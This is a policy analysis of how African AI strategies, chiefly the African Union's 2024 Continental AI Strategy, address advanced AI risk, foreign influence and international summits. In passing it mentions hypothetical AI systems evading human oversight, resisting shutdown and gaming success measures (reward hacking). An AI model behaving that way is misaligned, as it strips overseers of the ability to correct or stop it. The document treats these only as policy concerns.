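
China has built up its presence in Africa over many years through the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme, according to *Africa emerges as new arena in US-China competition over artificial intelligence* (2026) in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. The African texts contain little Chinese wording, and Chinese influence is more visible in diplomacy. RightsCon, an annual conference on digital and human rights, was due to meet in Zambia in May 2026, but the organisers had to abandon it after reported Chinese pressure on the Zambian government, according to *Rethinking Norm Setting in Africa's Digital Present* in Tech Policy Press. If the reports are right, the pressure affected who could discuss norms in Zambia but did not change the text of the country's 2024 AI strategy.

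Africa Confidential's *Who governs Africa's algorithms?* (2026) reports that Gulf states are also buying influence with data centres, under minimal regulation. One investment can involve two foreign partners backed by different governments, as Microsoft and G42's joint commitment to Kenya did.

Foundations usually appear in a text as an acknowledgement, but they have a larger effect through what they fund, as with the Gates Foundation's money for Rwanda's AI hub. Outside money also supports the critics. Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, supported the Techpoint Africa article that quotes Shilongo, and the Swiss National Science Foundation helped fund Yilma and Wodajo's research and workshop.

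The influence of advisory institutes is harder to trace because they often give advice in conversation. Kenya's strategy, for example, attributes no passage to the Tony Blair Institute. The Social Science Research Council, an American research body, published an analysis arguing that global AI summits and UN resolutions also heavily influence African governments' choices.

In *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices*, Sidney (2026) rejects the view that Africa is lagging and warns instead of "governance without power", in which governments write rules but lack leverage over the companies subject to them. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance and is named in the AU strategy's acknowledgements, thinks digital sovereignty does not require total independence, according to Developments Today's *A sovereignty push is colliding with infrastructure reality*.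 She suggests governments could respond by keeping stronger control of sensitive data, writing better purchasing rules and holding foreign providers to clearer standards of accountability. Much of this would happen in contracts, where a ministry can refuse a supplier's terms before it depends on the service.

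## What the texts say about advanced AI risk

Better purchasing rules can give an African ministry some control over the AI systems it buys, but no say in how foreign companies train their most capable models. Advanced AI risk means the risk of severe harm from such models, for example if they help someone make a mass-casualty weapon or act in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. African strategies discuss bias, privacy and job losses at length but hardly mention these dangers. The African Union made one recommendation on "existential risks" in its 2024 strategy and planned several bodies that could study them.

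### A search for seven terms

Searching the texts for common terms from the AI risk debate is a rough test of whether the drafters had advanced AI in mind. The seven terms are "artificial general intelligence" (a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks), "superintelligence" (one that far surpasses them), "loss of control", "existential", "catastrophic", "frontier" (as in "frontier AI", the most capable current models) and "biological weapons". The table covers the two continental texts and the published summary of Rwanda's national policy.

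| Text and version | Terms found | Passing mention or commitment | Closest other passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Africa's Blueprint, first edition, 2021 | None | Neither | Machines should not make life-and-death decisions |
| Rwanda's National AI Policy, published summary, 2023 | None | Neither | AI needs "ethical and safety precautions" so that it does not harm citizens |
| AU's Continental AI Strategy, adopted text, July 2024 | "Existential" once; "frontier" only in footnotes | A recommendation on existential risks; "frontier" only in titles and web addresses | States should regulate "advanced and complex AI Systems" |

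The African Union recommended that its Commission "coordinate and lead" Africa's part in international debates about AI governance and "future planetary and existential risks of AI". This commits the Commission to taking part in the talks, but the AU did not say what the risks are or how likely they are. The actions it listed are diplomatic, and include training delegates, agreeing common positions before major events and setting up a website that lists those events.

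The dates explain part of the pattern. Smart Africa published its Blueprint in 2021, and Rwanda's drafters finished their text in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the three texts, only the AU's strategy came after the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. But writers had been discussing superintelligence for years before 2021, so Smart Africa and Rwanda's drafters could have raised it if they had thought it mattered for their governments.

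A word search can also return irrelevant matches and miss relevant passages. In his foreword to the Government of Mauritius' *National AI Strategy 2025-2030*, the country's president calls AI the next frontier, a figure of speech about national development. Egypt's 2023 Charter warns developers about reward hacking, or gaming a measure of success, which is a typical concern of AI safety researchers. A search for the seven terms would miss that warning, as well as the AI risk and safety institute that Kenya planned in its 2025 strategy.

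### The AU's two accounts of risk

The AU's Continental AI Strategy describes the dangers of AI in two places. An early chapter lists environmental, system-level and structural risks, as well as risks to African values. The only system-level risks it names are bias and breaches of privacy. The list omits attacks on power grids and capable systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

The AU covers cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure in a later chapter on safety and security. It defined safe and secure AI as systems that unauthorised people cannot get into and that do not leak data, with any breach found and fixed quickly. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safety, which means preventing unintended harm, from security, which means protecting models and data from attackers. By that distinction, the AU defined only security,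 so a system that behaved dangerously without being hacked would still meet its definition of safe.

The safety chapter also lists three categories of threat. The AU took these from the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, reusing much of its wording and crediting it in a footnote. Britain published the annex with a set of other papers in October 2023, shortly before the summit.

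| Category | Wording in both texts | Added by the AU | Left out by the AU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital threats | "cyber-attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation, child sexual abuse images" | Gender-based violence that uses technology; illegal surveillance | The judgement that these threats were the most likely and would do the most harm up to 2025 |
| Politics and society | "democratic engagement and public trust in the institutions of government" | Nothing | The forecast that these risks would grow as more people used AI |
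| Physical security | "embedded in more physical systems, including critical infrastructure" | Military systems | The estimate that these risks would "likely rise" |

The AU's most important omission is the risk that AI could help people make weapons. The UK government listed "weapon instruction" among the most significant risks that could arise by 2025. Its analysts thought that generative AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and that AI companies' safeguards varied in effectiveness. Attackers would still have to obtain components, equipment and practical know-how, but these barriers had been falling.

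The omission was probably accidental. The AU's three categories match the bullet points in the annex's opening summary almost word for word, but the paragraph on weapons comes much later, so a drafter who copied the summary would have missed it. The AU also wrote the strategy hastily, which fits this explanation.

Haste cannot explain every gap. The drafters did not repeat the same summary's warning that unanticipated threats would "almost certainly" emerge. They did ask for continuing assessment of the risks from machine learning, which would serve a similar purpose if someone carried it out.

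Two other points in the annex would have been useful to African governments. British analysts warned that organisations could come to rely on opaque and fragile supply chains controlled by a few firms. This resembles African complaints about dependence on American technology companies, but the AU's safety chapter does not link the two. The analysts also warned that open-source models spread the technology more widely but may lack effective safeguards against misuse. GIZ's staff later advised governments to encourage open-source AI, so African officials need to weigh wider access against the risk of misuse.

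The annex covers only the period up to 2025. It says, for example, that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by then. The AU's strategy runs from 2025 to 2030, so it bases a five-year plan on a forecast that ended in the plan's first year. It also omits the forecast's end date, which might have prompted officials to look for a newer assessment.

The annex does not cover loss of control, so the drafters could not have copied it from there. The main paper in the British set did cover it, along with societal harms and misuse, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. A third paper considered whether AI systems could gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off, which the government noted many experts thought highly unlikely.

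The AU's drafters had probably come across the main paper, because the web address in their footnote includes its title. They had some reason not to rely on it, since the UK government's *Frontier AI* was a discussion paper, not official policy. But the AU could have put loss of control on its research agenda without judging how likely it was.

The AU went further than its source on military risk, a subject the British analysts had excluded. Besides autonomous weapons, the drafters described how AI could cause a war that nobody wanted. In their scenario, one state's system wrongly predicts an attack, and the state raises its military readiness. A rival sees this and does the same, which seems to confirm the prediction. This is the most serious danger the drafters worked through in any detail, though it falls outside their own definition of safety because it involves an error by a system rather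 than an attack on one.

### Bodies that could deal with advanced AI

Several of the bodies and measures in the AU's strategy could apply to very capable models, even though the drafters rarely mentioned such models.

| Provision | Stated task | Use for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regional AI Ethics Board | Review research groups' applications to develop novel, large-scale systems | Could examine a powerful model before anyone built it, probably only in Africa |
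| Safety and security centre | Analyse risks to the digital space, politics, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure | Could study foreign models, but weapons and loss of control are not in its remit |
| Research on short-, medium- and long-term risks | Fund projects, fellowships and research chairs | Broad enough to cover any risk |
| Annual conference on AI safety and security | Exchange experience and discuss "emerging themes" | Could take up any risk |
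| Expert group on peace and security | Assess AI's effects and support Africa's part in global talks | Autonomous weapons and accidental escalation |
| Public registers | List AI systems in use, the people affected and any incidents | Would include foreign systems once Africans used them |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Pay for bounty contests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave | Testers could work on any model they could get access to |

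The ethics board comes closest to a licensing system for advanced AI. Its remit, read literally, could include training a model in California, because the model might affect people in Lagos. But a foreign company would have no reason to apply, and the AU did not say what would happen if it didn't. The AU also did not define "large-scale" or say whether the board could refuse an application.

The board as planned would therefore mostly review African researchers, who lack the computers to train the most capable models. According to the African Union, Africa had 1.8% of the world's large data centres in 2023. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they train their models. An African equivalent would need rules on selling or using a model, and a market large enough that companies would rather comply than leave.

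Public registers and testing are more practical because they do not require a developer's cooperation. An office with access to a widely sold model could check whether it gives dangerous instructions in Hausa or Amharic that it refuses to give in English.

The planned safety centre has a different weakness. Its task is to analyse risks to the digital space, political systems and critical infrastructure, the categories that the AU took from the British summary, and these do not include weapons. If the drafters omitted weapons by accident, they also left them out of the remit of the body best placed to correct the mistake. Staff could still study weapons under infrastructure or peace and security, but they would have to stretch the remit.

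By August 2025 no African state had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, according to Segun and colleagues, who called for an African AI Safety Institute and an annual AU forum on AI safety and security. Some states had computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks. The AU had promised a similar centre and conference a year earlier, so it had apparently made little progress. It is unclear whether the Commission has since chosen the centre, held the conference or set up the ethics board.

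National plans are also at an early stage. South Africa proposed an AI Safety Institute in a draft policy that the Cabinet withdrew in June 2026. Kenya plans an institute, but its strategy gives no opening date or budget. Rwanda's new National AI Agency has AI safety in its remit but may spend more of its time promoting investment. Smart Africa's Africa AI Council could coordinate such bodies, though it has no working group on safety.

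### Resolution 473 and human control

Resolution 473, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2021, is the African text that bears most directly on loss of control, and it is older than any of these plans. In it, the Commission called on states to make sure that AI, robotics and other new technologies respect the African Charter and remain under human control. The Commission also said that human control should be codified as a human rights principle, and promised a study to develop standards.

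The AU strategy summarises the resolution in its survey of earlier African work but does not include human control among its own principles or recommendations. The drafters cannot have overlooked it, because the summary is accurate and the African Commission had a representative among the contributors. They may have thought that the principle on human rights and dignity covered it. But that principle concerns what AI does to people, and a system can respect everyone's rights today while its operators are losing the ability to correct it.

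The Blueprint took its rule on life-and-death decisions from a UN panel on digital cooperation. Egypt's Charter, which adapts UNESCO's wording, and the principles of Rwanda's utilities regulator also call for people to stay in control. African governments have therefore endorsed human control more often than the word search suggests, usually by adapting a UN text.

These statements mostly concern a person's power to overrule a particular decision, such as a refused benefit or a medical diagnosis. Researchers who worry about loss of control ask whether people could still correct or shut down a very capable system that resisted them, which is a harder problem. The African Commission's wording is broad enough to cover both.

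The resolution has limited legal force, unlike the Charter. A government could use the resolution to refuse a system that humans cannot override, for example in policing, but not to inspect a foreign laboratory. Turning human control into a binding principle, as the African Commission proposed, would give African diplomats a position on advanced AI that came from an African institution. So far the AU has asked them to take part in debates about existential risk without giving them a position to argue for.

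### Should African governments give it more attention?

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* makes the fullest African case for more work on advanced AI risk. Its 25 authors are mostly from African research institutions and include Rachel Adams, who contributed to the AU's strategy.

Segun and colleagues argue that the risks of frontier models are universal, though their effects will be uneven. Africans use less AI than people in richer regions, but the harm could be greater in countries with fewer resources to respond. They cite a 2024 paper by Cecil Abungu and colleagues, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, on this point. They also argue that the science of AI safety is still forming, so if governments stay away now, others will decide which risks to measure. Technology companies have been cutting back their internal safety work to compete.

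Their definition of AI safety covers security, ethical, socio-economic, environmental and technical harms as well as existential ones. Most of the African examples in their account of malicious use concern harms that have already happened. Police in Uganda said that facial recognition cameras had helped them track down more than 836 suspects, and activists feared that the government would use the cameras against its opponents. OpenAI banned the accounts of a Ghanaian youth group that had used ChatGPT to write comments about the presidential election.

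Some of the examples are weaker. Disinformation during the Ebola outbreaks of 2018 and 2020 led people to attack health workers, which shows that false information is dangerous but not that AI made it worse. There are no African cases of loss of control to cite, so any argument about it has to rest on reasoning about future systems.

Segun and colleagues also report that only 26.8% of the states they measured had taken any concrete action on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. If all of those states are African, the figure must be 11 out of 41, because no other fraction of the AU's 55 members or fewer rounds to 26.8%. The figure is weak evidence of action on advanced AI, because a rule on the accuracy of medical software would count. The number of states that have acted on mass-casualty weapons or loss of control is presumably much lower.

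The argument for putting present harms and access first starts from scarce resources. According to the African Union, about 40% of Africans used the internet in 2023, existing data centres met about a tenth of demand, and the continent invested very little in AI research. On this view, a government with few specialists can do more good by assigning them to work on electricity, data and training, or to help people whom existing systems already harm, than by asking them to study models it cannot influence. Yilma and Mutung'u similarly urge governments to find out how companies and public services use AI before passing new laws.

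The British papers offer some support for this view. The UK government expected generative AI to amplify existing risks rather than create wholly new ones, at least up to 2025. On that forecast, fraud and disinformation would deserve attention before less familiar risks. But the forecast period has ended, so a government planning for 2030 needs a newer one.

Limited resources are a stronger reason to forgo some kinds of safety work than others. An African ministry would learn little from trying to reproduce a foreign laboratory's tests at its own expense. The case for preparing for a severe attack is stronger because the defences are local. A state can control who buys dangerous pathogens and laboratory equipment without knowing how to build a language model, and the British analysts named access to components and equipment as one of the remaining barriers for attackers. Stronger protection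 for power grids would also help against ordinary criminals. These measures are worth taking even if the most capable models prove safer than their critics fear.

The two sides are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Segun and colleagues make five proposals, the first of which is to protect the human rights of the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms. The others include public education about AI and an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages. Few people who put present harms first would object to any of these.

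The real disagreement is over how to use scarce staff and what international meetings should discuss. Segun and colleagues worry that influential governments have concentrated on the technical side of safety and may overlook AI's effects on jobs and inequality. A broad definition of safety helps to correct that, but an institute responsible for elections, climate, employment, languages and loss of control could easily end up with nobody working on loss of control.

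### At the summits, in the network and at the UN

Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African states to endorse the Bletchley Declaration, the agreed statement of the 2023 summit in Britain. Its signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The same three states joined a ministerial statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. The ministers described AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons, or that evades human oversight, as a severe risk.

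Rwanda's Cabinet approved a national AI policy that used none of the vocabulary of advanced AI risk seven months before the government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. This suggests that Rwandan officials learned that vocabulary abroad, or at least found it useful there, and had not yet brought it into domestic policy. The summits may have brought such norms into African texts. The AU used a British summit paper, though without its parts on weapons and loss of control.

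The next summits had different priorities, which left less time for the dangers that ministers had named in Seoul. The AU Commission and several African governments signed the statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at the Paris summit of February 2025, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. The New Delhi meeting a year later was called the AI Impact Summit. The new priorities suited governments that wanted investment and access.

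Kenya is the only African state among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It joined without an institute of its own. Segun and colleagues list institutes in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, several of which have since replaced "safety" with "security" in their names. Membership gives Kenyan officials access to people who test the most capable models, but the Kenyan strategy includes no commitment to provide the staff and money they would need to do much of that testing themselves.

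The UN is the widest forum, because every African state has a vote there. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel on AI that governments had agreed to in the Global Digital Compact. The panel has forty members, with no more than two from any country. African members can make sure the panel considers evidence from the continent, but they do not represent their governments. Governments take part directly in the UN's separate dialogue on AI governance.

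The African Union attributed Africa's small part in international AI talks to practical obstacles. Most meetings take place in rich countries, and travel is expensive. Officials often do not hear about events in time, and few have the training to follow the technical discussions. Many of the Africans who take part as experts work abroad. The AU's remedies include bids to host global AI events in Africa and a body to coordinate member states' positions.
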